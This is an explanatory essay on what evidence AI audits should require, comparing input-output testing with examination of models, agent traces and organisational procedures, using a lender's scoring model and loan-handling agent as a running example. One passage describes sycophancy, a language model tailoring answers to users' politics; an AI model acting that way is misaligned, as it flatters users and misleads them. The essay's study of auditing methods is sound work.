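# What evidence an AI audit should require: input-output tests or the whole decision process

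## What an AI audit is and what it can examine

An AI audit is an independent, evidence-based check of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against a stated claim or standard. Regulators use audits to check whether a system meets the law, and companies use them to find faults before their customers do. Buyers, investors and insurers use them to decide whether to trust what a company tells them. In broad terms, auditors can change a system's inputs and measure its outputs, or they can examine how the system and the people around it turn inputs into outputs. These approaches produce different kinds of evidence, and people who write about audits disagree over which kind an audit should require.

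### Claims and evidence

People use "auditing", "impact assessment", "red-teaming" (adversarial testing) and "evaluation" interchangeably in some places and quite distinctly in others, as Bogen (2025) complained in *Assessing AI*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit. Audits are usually distinguished by their independence. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as systematic, independent and evidence-based. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) is more permissive and includes internal auditors chosen from a company's own staff, alongside external auditors the company hires and third parties it does not hire, such as regulators and journalists. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which comes from the audit firm BABL AI, accepts an auditor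 paid by the audited company if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. Independence therefore comes in degrees, but outsiders who must rely on an audit's result need the auditor to have some.

An auditor also needs a specific claim to check. If a lender says only that its loan-scoring model is fair, no test result would settle the claim. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) says that a checkable claim names the system, the behaviour, the conditions and the criterion for passing. The paper is about robustness, a system's capacity to keep working acceptably when conditions change, but the same four parts apply to other claims. The lender might claim that its current scoring model, given complete applications, changes an applicant's score by at most two points when only the postcode changes. Lam and colleagues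 add that the criteria must let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence she can obtain. A company can still choose claims so modest that confirming them is worth little. For that reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable systems, recommends that auditors measure companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own statements.

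Audit evidence is any information that bears on whether the claim is true, including test results, logs, monitoring data, documents and interviews with staff. A test alone is not an audit, because the auditor still has to judge whether the results are enough to support the claim and how far the conclusion extends. The auditor does not have to run the tests. Lam and colleagues distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, in which the company tests it and the auditor examines the quality of that work. They favour verification, partly because auditors who run their own tests may be less able to judge them impartially, but they grant that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. Verification also lets the lender choose which applications to test, unless the criteria specify them.

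### Two questions about one loan

The lender's model takes details from the application form, including income, existing debts, years in the current job and postcode, and returns a score. The lender grants a loan if the score clears a cut-off. The lender later hands the whole file to an AI agent, a language model that can operate other software. The agent reads the application, asks for missing payslips, orders a credit report, runs the scoring model, reaches a decision and writes to the applicant.

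A lender has refused an applicant a loan, and she suspects that her address counted against her. An auditor can test this by resubmitting her application with only the postcode changed. Changing one factor while keeping the others fixed is called an intervention, and it is used to show what that factor causes. If the refusal becomes an approval, the postcode made the difference in her case. An AI agent may give different answers to identical applications, so the auditor has to repeat the test many times before drawing a conclusion from a reversal. Comparing last year's approval rates across postcodes would not show that the postcode itself made a difference, because people in different postcodes also differ in income and debt.

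An auditor can therefore find out from outside whether changing an input changes the decision, but this doesn't show how the lender reached the decision. The model may rely on the postcode because local house prices are falling, or because the postcode is a proxy for the applicant's ethnicity, meaning a permitted input that carries information about a forbidden one. An outside auditor can miss even more with the agent. Two refusal letters can look alike even though the agent read the right credit report in one case and, in the other, read one for someone with the same name or never ordered one.

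### Three senses of "process"

People who call for evidence about "the process" behind a decision often mean different things by it. They may mean the calculation inside the model, the steps the working system took, or the procedures of the organisation that runs it. Brundage and colleagues list records an auditor might ask for, which divide along similar lines. They include activations and gradients from inside the model, logs and routing rules from the system, and approval emails, board minutes and staff interviews from the organisation. The list was written with frontier developers in mind, but a lender has equivalents for most of these.

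| Sense of "process" | At the lender | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's computation | How the scoring model turns a form into a score | Examination of the model's internals; the model's own explanations, so far as they are faithful, meaning that they report what actually produced the output |
| The steps of the deployed system | What the agent read, which tools it called and in what order, where an employee stepped in | The agent's trace, which is the recorded sequence of its messages, tool calls and results; other system logs |
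| The organisation's procedures | How the lender chose its data, tested the model, set the cut-off and handles complaints | Policies, minutes, internal test reports, interviews, observation of staff at work |

Evidence about one of these is poor evidence about the others. A lender with exemplary procedures may still run a model that penalises certain postcodes, and a clean trace can confirm that the agent called the scoring model without showing what the score was based on. Input-output tests examine none of the three directly, but they do constrain all of them. If a file's score stays the same when the postcode changes, that change made no difference to that file, whatever happened in between.

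### What the auditor may see

Which of these things an auditor can examine depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) supplies terms for the kinds of access, which Owotogbe and colleagues also use. Black-box access lets the auditor only query a system and see its outputs. At the lender, the auditor sends in test applications and reads the scores. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers set by training), activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given application) and gradients (measures of how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly). It also lets the auditor train the model further and see what happens. There are many levels between black-box and white-box access, such as being able to see the probabilities behind an output. Outside-the-box access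 covers the records around the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and the results of the company's own tests.

White-box and outside-the-box access each allow checks that the other does not. According to Casper and colleagues, an auditor with only outside-the-box access cannot query the model, and one with full white-box access but no records cannot evaluate the training data or the developer's methods. Developers can also give white-box access without handing over the model. Under what Casper and colleagues call "de facto" white-box access, the auditor can run any analysis she likes through an interface that does not let her copy the weights.

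Writers apply the labels black-box, grey-box and white-box differently in borderline cases. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access. They treat samples of internal logs as grey-box, yet list system logs in general as information about the system, so their scheme does not clearly classify an agent's trace. The labels are therefore a poor description of what an auditor saw, and Casper and colleagues argue that readers cannot properly interpret an audit's results without knowing the auditor's access and methods.

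Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that most outside evaluators get black-box access. Cen and Alur's view that every auditor should have at least this much access is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that it is too little for a rigorous audit.

### Two older traditions

Both methods began outside AI. Testing from outside comes from the paired-applicant test, in which researchers send employers, landlords or clinics applicants who differ in only one characteristic, such as race, sex, age or religion, and compare the responses. Social scientists have run these tests since the 1950s. In a well-known example from 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés under white-sounding or Black-sounding names, and the white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback. The researchers did not see the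 employers' reasoning or ask anyone's permission. An auditor who resubmits a loan application with a new postcode is using the same design under better conditions. She can put the same file through the model twice with only the postcode changed, whereas an employer would notice the same résumé under two names.

The other ancestor of the AI audit is the audit of company accounts. Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 required directors to give investors audited financial statements. An auditor of accounts tests transactions, for example by matching a sample of payments to invoices. She also tests the controls over payments, such as whether a second person has to approve large ones and whether someone did so all year. Sound controls give some reason to trust the payments outside the sample, and bad transactions can reveal that a control exists only on paper. From the 1980s, auditors gave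 more weight to companies' processes, looking for risks before they turned into losses. These audits depend on the company's cooperation and are meant to reassure, whereas discrimination testers usually set out to expose wrongdoing. Lam and colleagues model their AI audit on the financial audit and say that such audits exist to provide "comfort".

AI auditing has inherited both approaches. Technology-oriented audits assess what a system puts out for different inputs. Process-oriented audits assess the quality management of the company behind the system, including how it trains staff, assembles data, tests before release and monitors afterwards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes general guidance on such audits in *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). "Process" here refers only to the organisation's procedures. Examining a model's internal computation,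 or following an agent step by step, fits neither label well, and a rule that requires a "process audit" without defining the term may produce only paperwork about procedures.

*The argument for holistic AI audits*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, shows what auditors miss when they examine only results or only procedures. An employer whose hiring algorithm favours some groups can adjust its scores by group until the results look balanced. American law forbids this, but an auditor who sees only the results will find nothing wrong. An auditor who sees only the procedures may approve well-intentioned safeguards that do not work.

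### Which parts of a system published audits cover

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents that looked beyond the model itself to its connections with other components, with its surroundings or with other AI systems. The documents were chosen on that basis from 4,259, nearly all found through database searches in November 2024, so they do not represent AI audits in general. About two-thirds of the 58 propose an audit method rather than apply an existing one. The review also cites a 2025 count by Rismani and colleagues of responsible-AI measures in general, in which 57% targeted the model and 3% the full system.

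Within this set, 88% of documents covered the input data, 67% the model, 66% its output and 48% the user's interaction with it. Beyond the technical pipeline, 78% covered the wider social setting and 52% the environment in which the system operates. Davis and colleagues were most interested in the connections between these parts, and the lender has every kind they describe. There are connections between components, as when the web form passes an income figure to the scoring model, perhaps in the wrong format. There are also connections between the system and its surroundings, as when a loan officer decides how far to trust a score, and between one AI system and another, as when the agent's summary of a file feeds the scoring model. An audit can cover all of these at once. The review's example is a scheme for generative AI by Jakob Mökander and two co-authors, with separate sub-audits for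 the model, the applications built on it and governance.

The documents proposed narrower measurements than the coverage suggests. Technical performance was the most common measure, appearing in 69%, and many authors equated a model's accuracy with the performance of the whole system. Oversight, meaning whether somebody has clear authority over decisions and exercises it, appeared in 7%. Only 45% used the word "auditor", often without indicating that person's position or qualifications. A lender looking for precedents for auditing how its agent handles a whole file would find few here, since finance accounted for 5% of the documents and healthcare for about a third.

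## The argument over whether cause and effect are enough

An auditor can show from input-output tests alone that a lender's system refused an applicant a loan because of her postcode. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether the auditor should have to show more than this. Some think a well-tested link between cause and effect is often the best evidence available, in medicine as much as in computing. Others think it leaves out things an audit is meant to find, such as why the link holds and whether the lender applied the same rule to everyone.

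### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 for relying on tested results, using examples from medicine. Clinicians prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

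London concluded that demanding explainable AI can harm patients where people poorly understand the underlying causes. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because its staff can follow the reasoning will miss some diagnoses. Without firm evidence of an offsetting benefit, he wrote, a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice". Under his fairly strict alternative, regulators would confine each system to the tasks on which tests had shown it to be accurate. Developers would compare it with standard care in forward-looking trials before release and keep checking it afterwards.

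This position resembles reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. According to reliabilism, a person has good grounds for a belief if the method behind it tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not she can explain why the method works. On this view, a loan officer may rely on a scoring model with a long record of correct predictions. But it is hard to decide which method the record belongs to. Suppose the model predicted defaults well for 50,000 past applicants, of whom only 300 were self-employed, and the next applicant is self-employed. Her score comes from "the lender's model", which has an excellent record, and also from "the lender's model applied to the self-employed", which has hardly any. Philosophers call this the generality problem. An auditor can't tell from the record alone which description to use, but might be able to by learning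 how the model handles irregular income.

One of London's own examples raises a similar difficulty. A neural network trained on hospital records ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The ranking was correct because hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit would have turned away people in danger. London concludes that a model should be validated on the exact decision it will inform, and sees no need to make the model itself interpretable. This seems right but incomplete. More tests on patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the ranking, and an auditor could see that it was unsafe for deciding admissions only if she knew how those hospitals treated asthma. London's remedy therefore requires evidence about where the data came from, even if it doesn't require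 any about the network's internals.

*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) argues that the charge of prejudice can also be made against those who prefer a more accurate black box. Whether a diagnostic model helps patients depends on how doctors and patients interpret its output, so preferring the black box may itself lead to deaths.

### Whether machines face a double standard

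*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) points out that human decisions are opaque too, because judges and officials often don't know what moved them, and the reasons they give can hide the real ones. A judge may settle on the fair outcome first and look for a precedent afterwards. Courts accept an explanation that names the main factors and roughly how much each one weighed, without requiring an account of what happened in the judge's brain. Zerilli and colleagues think a machine that can supply the same kind of explanation has met the human standard. For instance, an insurer might tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if no more than a tenth of her driving had been at night. An auditor can produce explanations of this kind by changing inputs.

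They want periodic independent reviews of performance for high-stakes decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them, so their conclusion is narrower than the claim that outputs are enough. They also accept that a stricter standard for machines would be reasonable once machines became much more accurate and less biased than people.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that machines may be as transparent as people but argues that their opacity is of a worse kind. Human minds evolved slowly and work in much the same way, so even their hidden prejudices are familiar. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals, and they may discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for. This is a good reason to demand more evidence about machines, but it doesn't establish which kind. Zerilli and colleagues could answer that an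 unfamiliar decision-maker needs wider testing. That answer is weaker against Hill's worry about unforeseen kinds of discrimination, because testers can only vary factors they have thought of.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, draw a different lesson from the opacity of human decisions. If a rejected applicant's lawyer asks a manager whether he would have hired her had she been a man, his answer is unreliable because he may be lying or may not know. With a hiring algorithm, the lawyer can change the applicant's recorded sex and run it again. Kleinberg and colleagues add that reading code does not generally reveal what a program will do, so one has to run it. Both points seem to support input-output testing, but they also want the law to make firms keep the training data and the objective, meaning the outcome that the developers told the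 algorithm to predict.

They want these records because two algorithms are involved. The "screener" scores applicants, and the "trainer" builds the screener from past data. People decide what the trainer is to predict, which inputs it may use and which past cases it learns from. A data-entry firm, for example, could measure productivity by the data each person enters or by the hours each person spends at work, and counting hours may disadvantage women who do more of the childcare. Tests on the finished screener may show that women score lower, but not that the firm had another measure available. With the records, an auditor can retrain on the other measure and see how much of the gap goes away. She can also train her own version from the same materials, and if hers predicts much better, she has reason to suspect that somebody skimped on the original or tampered with it.

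This reconstruction works for the lender's scoring model, which learned from past loans to predict one outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues say that other kinds of algorithm need their own analysis, and the lender's AI agent is one of them. It runs on a general-purpose language model that another company trained on vast amounts of text. The lender probably could not hand over that training data.

### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

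Philosophers of medicine have argued for years about what it takes to establish that one thing causes another. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, hold that it normally takes two kinds of evidence. The first is evidence of difference-making, for example that people who take a drug recover more often than similar people who don't. The second is evidence of a mechanism that links the drug to the recovery. Correlations can arise by chance, from biased data or from a hidden common cause, and a known mechanism helps to rule these out. They add that doctors use causal claims to explain as well as to predict, and that an explanation has to point to a mechanism.

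Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, offers counterexamples. Doctors accept general anaesthesia, and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's tremors, without a settled account of how either works. The history that Russo and Williamson cite can also be used against them. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis showed by comparison that antiseptic procedures reduced deaths from childbed fever. His colleagues rejected the finding, arguably because no germ theory existed to explain it, and Howick comments that mothers and babies died while doctors waited for a mechanism.

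His most instructive case is hormone replacement therapy. Several studies found that women who took it had less heart disease. Researchers also had a mechanism that would explain this, because oestrogen was thought to lower blood fats, widen blood vessels and reduce clotting. Then a large randomised trial, published in 2002, suggested that women on the therapy were more likely to die of heart disease. The earlier studies had compared women who chose the treatment, or whose doctors chose it for them, with women who did not take it. The women who did not take it also died more often from homicide, which the therapy could not explain, so the groups probably differed in other ways. Both of Russo and Williamson's kinds of evidence had supported the wrong conclusion, and one well-controlled experiment was enough to overturn it. *The Russo-Williamson Theses in the social sciences* (2012) tested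 their requirement outside medicine, against research on what determines unemployment, and found that it did not hold.

Defenders have responded by weakening the requirement. The philosopher Donald Gillies requires only that a mechanism be plausible given existing knowledge, a standard met by the link between smoking and lung cancer as researchers understood it in the 1970s. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, distinguishes evidence that comes from studying a mechanism from evidence of any type that a mechanism exists. Williamson told Howick that he meant the latter, and that a randomised trial could supply it. Howick found this circular because it seems to assume that every effect has a mechanism.

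For software the assumption is harmless. If changing only the postcode changes a file's score, some path inside the model must lead from postcode to score, so the auditor has met Williamson's requirement without inspecting the model. She also has much less reason to worry about hidden common causes than an epidemiologist does, because she set the postcode herself. Russo and Williamson's argument therefore supports white-box audits less than it first appears to. The argument is stronger when the auditor has to predict what will happen to applicants unlike those she tested, or after the lender updates the model. She can't tell from past results alone which of them will still hold, but she may be able to if she knows the mechanism.

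### A refusal with two sufficient causes

Even a perfectly controlled test can miss a cause. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who earns less than £25,000 and also refuses anyone whose postcode is on a list. An applicant earns £21,000 and lives in a listed postcode. Let I equal 1 if the income rule applies to her and 0 if it doesn't, let P do the same for the postcode rule, and let D equal 1 for a refusal. Then D = max(I, P), so that either rule is enough. The auditor can submit four versions of the file:

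| Income | Postcode | I | P | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £21,000 (actual) | Listed (actual) | 1 | 1 | Refused |
| £30,000 | Listed | 0 | 1 | Refused |
| £21,000 | Unlisted | 1 | 0 | Refused |
| £30,000 | Unlisted | 0 | 0 | Approved |

An auditor who changes one thing at a time sees only the first three rows. Raising the income leaves the refusal in place, and so does moving the applicant to another postcode. She might report that neither mattered, though together they account for the whole decision. The same problem arises in law with the "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives* (Grozdanovski, 2024) traces that test to the idea that a cause is a condition necessary for its effect. Here neither the income nor the postcode is necessary for the refusal, because either one is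 enough to produce it.

The fourth row fixes this by changing both income and postcode. Kleinberg and colleagues allow for such cases when they ask what would happen if a feature "or features" of the applicant changed. The auditor can now compare the second and fourth rows and see that, for someone on £30,000, the postcode alone decides the outcome. The third and fourth rows show the same for income. Formal definitions of causation by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl similarly let the investigator change other factors while she tests the one that interests her.

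The number of tests grows quickly when the auditor changes several fields at once. With 20 fields on the form and one alternative value for each, there are 20 single changes, 190 pairs, 1,140 triples, and more than a million combinations in all. The auditor needs some idea of which fields to pair, and she could get one immediately from the lender's rulebook.

No number of test applications could show which checks a program ran to reach its decision, either. Three programs might each approve only applicants who pass both an income check and a postcode check. The first checks income and stops if the applicant fails, the second checks the postcode and stops if the applicant fails, and the third always checks both. All three return the same decision for every possible application. If the lender tells an applicant who failed on income that it never looked at her address, that is true only of the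 first program. To find out which program handled her file, the auditor needs the code that ran or a log of its steps.

The log also leaves out any rule the program didn't reach. If the program checked income first, it recorded "income below threshold, refuse" and never got to the postcode. The applicant finds a better-paid job, applies again and is refused because of her postcode, which she could not have predicted from the first record. Test applications would have revealed the problem. The evidence an auditor needs therefore depends on what the lender has claimed. An auditor can use tests to establish whether the applicant's address could lead to a refusal when she would otherwise get the loan, but only the record can show whether it played any part in the refusal she received.

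### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

Some claims concern a whole set of past decisions, but test applications show only how the model treats the auditor's files on the day she sends them. They do not show that the lender used the same model on last month's customers, or that nobody adjusted the cut-off with a particular applicant in mind. They therefore do not establish what Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, call procedural regularity, which means that the decision-maker fixed the rule before knowing whom it would affect and then applied it to everyone.

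They propose to prove it with cryptography, so the lender doesn't have to publish its rule. Before any applications arrive, the lender publishes a commitment, a string of characters that hides the rule but makes it impractical to substitute another one later. With each decision, the lender issues a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to this applicant's data, gives this result. A reader can check the proof without learning anything else. If the rule involves chance, as in a lottery for visas, the lender must also show that it couldn't influence the draw. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes the resulting logs as open to public verification, with a fuller record kept for later investigation.

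An unfair rule, such as one that refuses everyone from a listed postcode, would pass every one of these checks as long as the lender applied it consistently. The proofs also take the data as entered, so they would not reveal that a clerk had typed the wrong income. Someone still has to examine what the rule does, and test applications are a good way to do that. The proofs complement these tests because they can show that the model the auditor tested is the same one used on the public's applications.

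### What testing from outside can miss

While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input-output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, and their paper is in effect a long response to it.

Critics of input-output testing mainly argue that a modern AI system accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so testers have to guess which ones matter and miss unusual failures. One failed query proves that a fault exists, but even a thousand successful queries prove nothing about the next one unless the auditor makes some further assumption. Testers with only outside access also can't tell which part of a system produced a result. If a chatbot declines a dangerous request, the model may have declined or a separate filter may have caught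 the reply, and the difference matters if someone later removes the filter. Tests also provide little guidance on how to repair a fault. Developers can train the model on the examples that failed, but this may leave the underlying problem in place.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the alternative with sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might worry that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. From outside, she can only collect pairs of answers and look for slanted ones. With white-box access, she can train a classifier, a small program that sorts examples into groups, to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics and so can't be tailoring its answers to them. Such evidence that a fault is absent is hard to get from queries.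 But it depends on the classifier being able to find the information if it is there, and Casper and colleagues say that such methods are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models remains an unsolved problem.

Cen and Alur offer what is probably the best defence of testing from outside. They argue that its results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, and that the same test works on any type of model. A test that finds no errors is also evidence that errors are rare. If an auditor draws 3,000 applications at random from the lender's real customers and finds no errors, she can be about 95% confident that the error rate among such customers is below one in a thousand. Applying that result to future applications assumes they will resemble past ones, which is often reasonable for a lender with a steady flow of similar customers. The assumption fails when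 an attacker is searching for an input that breaks the system. Casper and colleagues are most persuasive about systems that face attackers or whose rare failures would be disastrous.

### When people must answer for their process or their results

Psychologists have studied a version of this question in people. They distinguish process accountability, where someone has to justify how she reached a judgement, from outcome accountability, where she has to answer for how it turned out. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999, in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, and found that holding people to account improves their thinking only under special conditions. It helps most when people learn, before they make up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know, and when that audience cares about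 accuracy and cares more about process than about particular outcomes. People who know what the audience thinks tend to drift towards its view, and those who have already committed themselves tend to focus on defending what they did.

Later experiments made the advantage of process accountability look less general. Bart de Langhe and two co-authors reported three studies in 2011 in which people predicted an outcome from several cues. Process accountability produced better judgements than outcome accountability when the cues simply added up, but not when the effect of one cue depended on another, as it does in the two-rule loan. The researchers argue that having to justify a process encourages people to weigh cues one by one, which doesn't help when the cues interact.

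In 2017 Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues published results from a ten-month forecasting tournament in which they randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters who were judged on their accuracy did better than those judged on their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those judged on their reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others. Forecasters judged on both were more accurate than those judged only on reasoning, and shared knowledge better than those judged only on accuracy.

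This applies to the people who build a scoring model and act on its scores, not to the model itself, whose output does not depend on whether an audit is coming. Outcome accountability worked in the tournament partly because forecasters found out whether they had been right. A lender gets only part of that feedback, because it learns which borrowers default but not which of the people it refused would have repaid. An auditor therefore cannot judge the refusals by their outcomes and has to examine how the lender made them. Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests telling staff about that examination before they design the model, since afterwards they will have a design to defend.

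## Testing how inputs change outputs

Before an auditor sends a lender any test files, she has to decide what claim she is testing, which applicants it covers, what result would count against the lender and how often she is willing to be wrong. Otherwise she could keep changing the files, the measure or the threshold until she got the answer she expected. She then changes the inputs and counts the lender's decisions.

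### From a claim to a set of test files

Suppose the lender claims that changing applicants' postcodes changes the approval rate by no more than two percentage points. This is a claim about an average, so it could be true even if the postcode decided the outcome for a few applicants. If the lender had claimed that no decision depends on a postcode, a single decision that changed when only the postcode was changed would refute it, provided the system always gives the same answer to the same application.

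The choice of applicants affects the result because most applicants are far from the cut-off. Someone with a high income and no debts will get the loan whatever their address, and someone with no income or savings will be refused. So an auditor who draws files at random from last year's applicants will measure a smaller effect than one who picks borderline cases. Each result is correct for its own population, so the auditor should state which one she tested. If she can see scores as well as decisions, she can detect smaller effects, since a score can change without crossing the cut-off.

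To build the test files, she copies each application and changes only the postcode. Everything else in the two versions must match, which is easy to get wrong when the files go out in batches. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) changed the names on job applications and asked language models to rate them from 1 to 5. In a follow-up test of different instructions, they happened to put Black names on weaker applications. Those applications had earlier averaged 2.96, against 3.39 for the ones given white names. One version of the instructions seemed to produce a gap of 0.32 points between the groups, but the gap fell to 0.01 when they compared ratings of the same applications.

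Because an AI agent can answer identical files differently, the auditor also submits exact copies and counts how often the decisions differ. She can choose each new test based on earlier answers, which Cen and Alur note can catch more violations without raising more false alarms. At the lender, she might concentrate on files near the cut-off, but she would then have to reweight the results before applying them to ordinary applicants.

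### A thousand pairs of loan files

Say the auditor submits 1,000 pairs of files that differ only in the postcode, A or B, and gets these decisions:

| The lender approves | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both versions | 340 |
| Only the version with postcode A | 60 |
| Only the version with postcode B | 30 |
| Neither version | 570 |

The lender approves 400 of the 1,000 files with postcode A and 370 with postcode B, so the approval rates are 40% and 37%, and the effect is 3 percentage points. The auditor can also calculate the effect from the pairs that disagree. The lender approves 60 files only with postcode A and 30 only with postcode B, which gives (60 − 30) / 1,000 = 0.03.

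She then has to ask whether chance could have produced this. The 910 pairs with matching decisions favour neither postcode. If the postcode made no difference on average, each of the other 90 would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. Ninety tosses give 45 heads on average, with a standard deviation of √(90 × ¼), or about 4.7. Sixty is 15 more than expected, which is about 3.2 standard deviations. Writing b and c for the two kinds of disagreement, the general formula is

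z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 30 / √90 ≈ 3.2

If a lender's system treated the two postcodes alike, a gap this large in either direction would appear in fewer than two audits out of a thousand. This calculation is called McNemar's test. Some auditors correct for small samples by subtracting 1 from the difference before dividing, which lowers z to about 3.1 here.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the auditor had sent 1,000 files with postcode A and 1,000 unrelated files with postcode B, the same approval rates would have given a z of only 1.4, which could easily arise by chance. Differences in income and debt between the two groups of applicants could have hidden the effect of the postcode.

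The test assesses only the average effect. If the system always gives the same answer to the same file, the postcode decided the outcome in all 90 of the pairs that disagree, including the 30 that went against the trend. Had those pairs split 45 to 45, the average effect would have been zero, but 90 applicants' loans would still have depended on their postcode.

### Who has to prove the case

The auditor's estimate of 3 points is above the claimed maximum of 2, but it is too uncertain to show that the lender has failed. Its standard error is about 0.94 points, so the true effect could plausibly be as low as 1.4 or as high as 4.6 (allowing a 5% chance of error at each end).

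Cen and Alur treat this as hypothesis testing. They write f for the system and g(f) for a measure of how far it departs from the requirement, defined so that the system complies when g(f) ≤ 0. For the lender, g(f) is the size of the gap in approval rates minus the permitted gap. The auditor needs evidence (here, the 1,000 pairs), a decision rule that turns the evidence into a verdict, and a tolerance, which is the highest rate of false accusations she will accept. She also needs a model, which is her set of assumptions about how the system produced the evidence. For example, she might assume that the test files resemble those of the lender's real customers.

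The verdict also depends on what the auditor presumes. She can presume that the lender complies and look for evidence strong enough to overturn that, or presume that it doesn't and leave the lender to prove otherwise. Cen and Alur compare this to the legal burden of proof. The lender fails under either presumption if the permitted gap is 1 point, and passes under either if it is 5 points. With the 2 points the lender actually claimed, the same evidence leads to a pass if she presumes compliance and a fail if she presumes the opposite.

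The presumption also affects how much the lender wants to disclose. Suppose the lender allows only 100 pairs, and 6 favour postcode A and 3 favour B. The estimate is still 3 points, but the plausible range now runs from about −2 to 8, so the auditor could no longer show a violation even if the permitted gap were 1 point. A lender that is presumed compliant therefore benefits from a small audit, while one that has to prove its compliance will want a large one. Cen and Alur find that New York City's law on automated hiring tools leaves the presumption unclear, because its rules call for "statistically significant" data without saying what the auditor should presume. A statistically significant result can only count against a presumption, so an auditor who presumes compliance can never obtain a statistically significant finding that an employer complied.

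The same framework helps to determine how much access the auditor needs. She can estimate approval rates from queries alone if she knows what the applicant population looks like. Training data would be a poor substitute for queries, because developers can build many different models from the same data. Cen and Alur think she may need to know more about the model before she can interpret any test of other claims, such as a claim that a developer has made a model "forget" someone's records. She also can't use queries to learn what the developers intended, which matters in law when intent affects guilt.

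Testing many fields raises the chance of a false alarm, so auditors need to correct for it. An auditor who tests 20 harmless fields separately, with a 5% false-alarm rate each time, has about a 64% chance of falsely accusing the lender at least once. She can demand stronger evidence for each field, but then she will miss more real effects.

### What the impact ratio measures

Many audits never change an input. They compare how often a system favours different groups among the people who actually applied, usually with the impact ratio:

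impact ratio = approval rate of one group / approval rate of the group with the highest rate

If the lender approves 30% of applicants from one ethnic group and 40% from another, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. This is below 0.8, the usual warning level in American employment practice. Some laws require employers to report the ratio.

An approval-rate ratio of 0.75 does not show that ethnicity affected any decision. Suppose the lender approves half of the applicants above a certain income and a fifth of those below it, whatever their ethnicity. If two-thirds of the applicants in one ethnic group and one-third in the other are above that income, the groups' approval rates are 40% and 30%. Changing the ethnicity recorded on a file would not change any decision.

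The ratio can also be above 0.8 when there is a causal effect. In the thousand-pair test, the approval rates of 37% and 40% give a ratio of 0.925, although the auditor has good evidence that the postcode causes some people to be refused a loan. Very low or very high approval rates can also make the ratio misleading. Approval rates of 1% and 2% give a ratio of 0.5, though they differ by only one percentage point. A lender that approves 80% of one group and 95% of another has a ratio of 0.84, but it refuses the first group four times as often.

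But unlike the paired test, the impact ratio reflects the combined effect of every input on the people who actually applied, and an auditor can calculate it from past records without querying the system. A low ratio is a good reason to investigate which inputs produce the gap.

### Direct effects, proxies and paths

One way to do this is to scramble an input. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), Datta, Sen and Zick imagine a removal company whose hiring system takes both gender and the ability to lift heavy weights as inputs. The two are correlated, so women's low hiring rate could be due to either. The auditor replaces each woman's recorded gender with a value drawn at random from the applicant pool, and the number of women hired stays the same. When she does this with lifting ability instead, more women get the job. The system was therefore relying on lifting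 ability, which the company might be able to defend as a business necessity. Their measure of an input's influence is

influence of input i = Q(real files) − Q(files with input i randomised)

where Q is whatever the auditor cares about. If Q is the gap between two groups' approval rates, an input with high influence is a proxy that helps to produce the gap. This is more informative than finding that an input is correlated with ethnicity, because the system might ignore that input.

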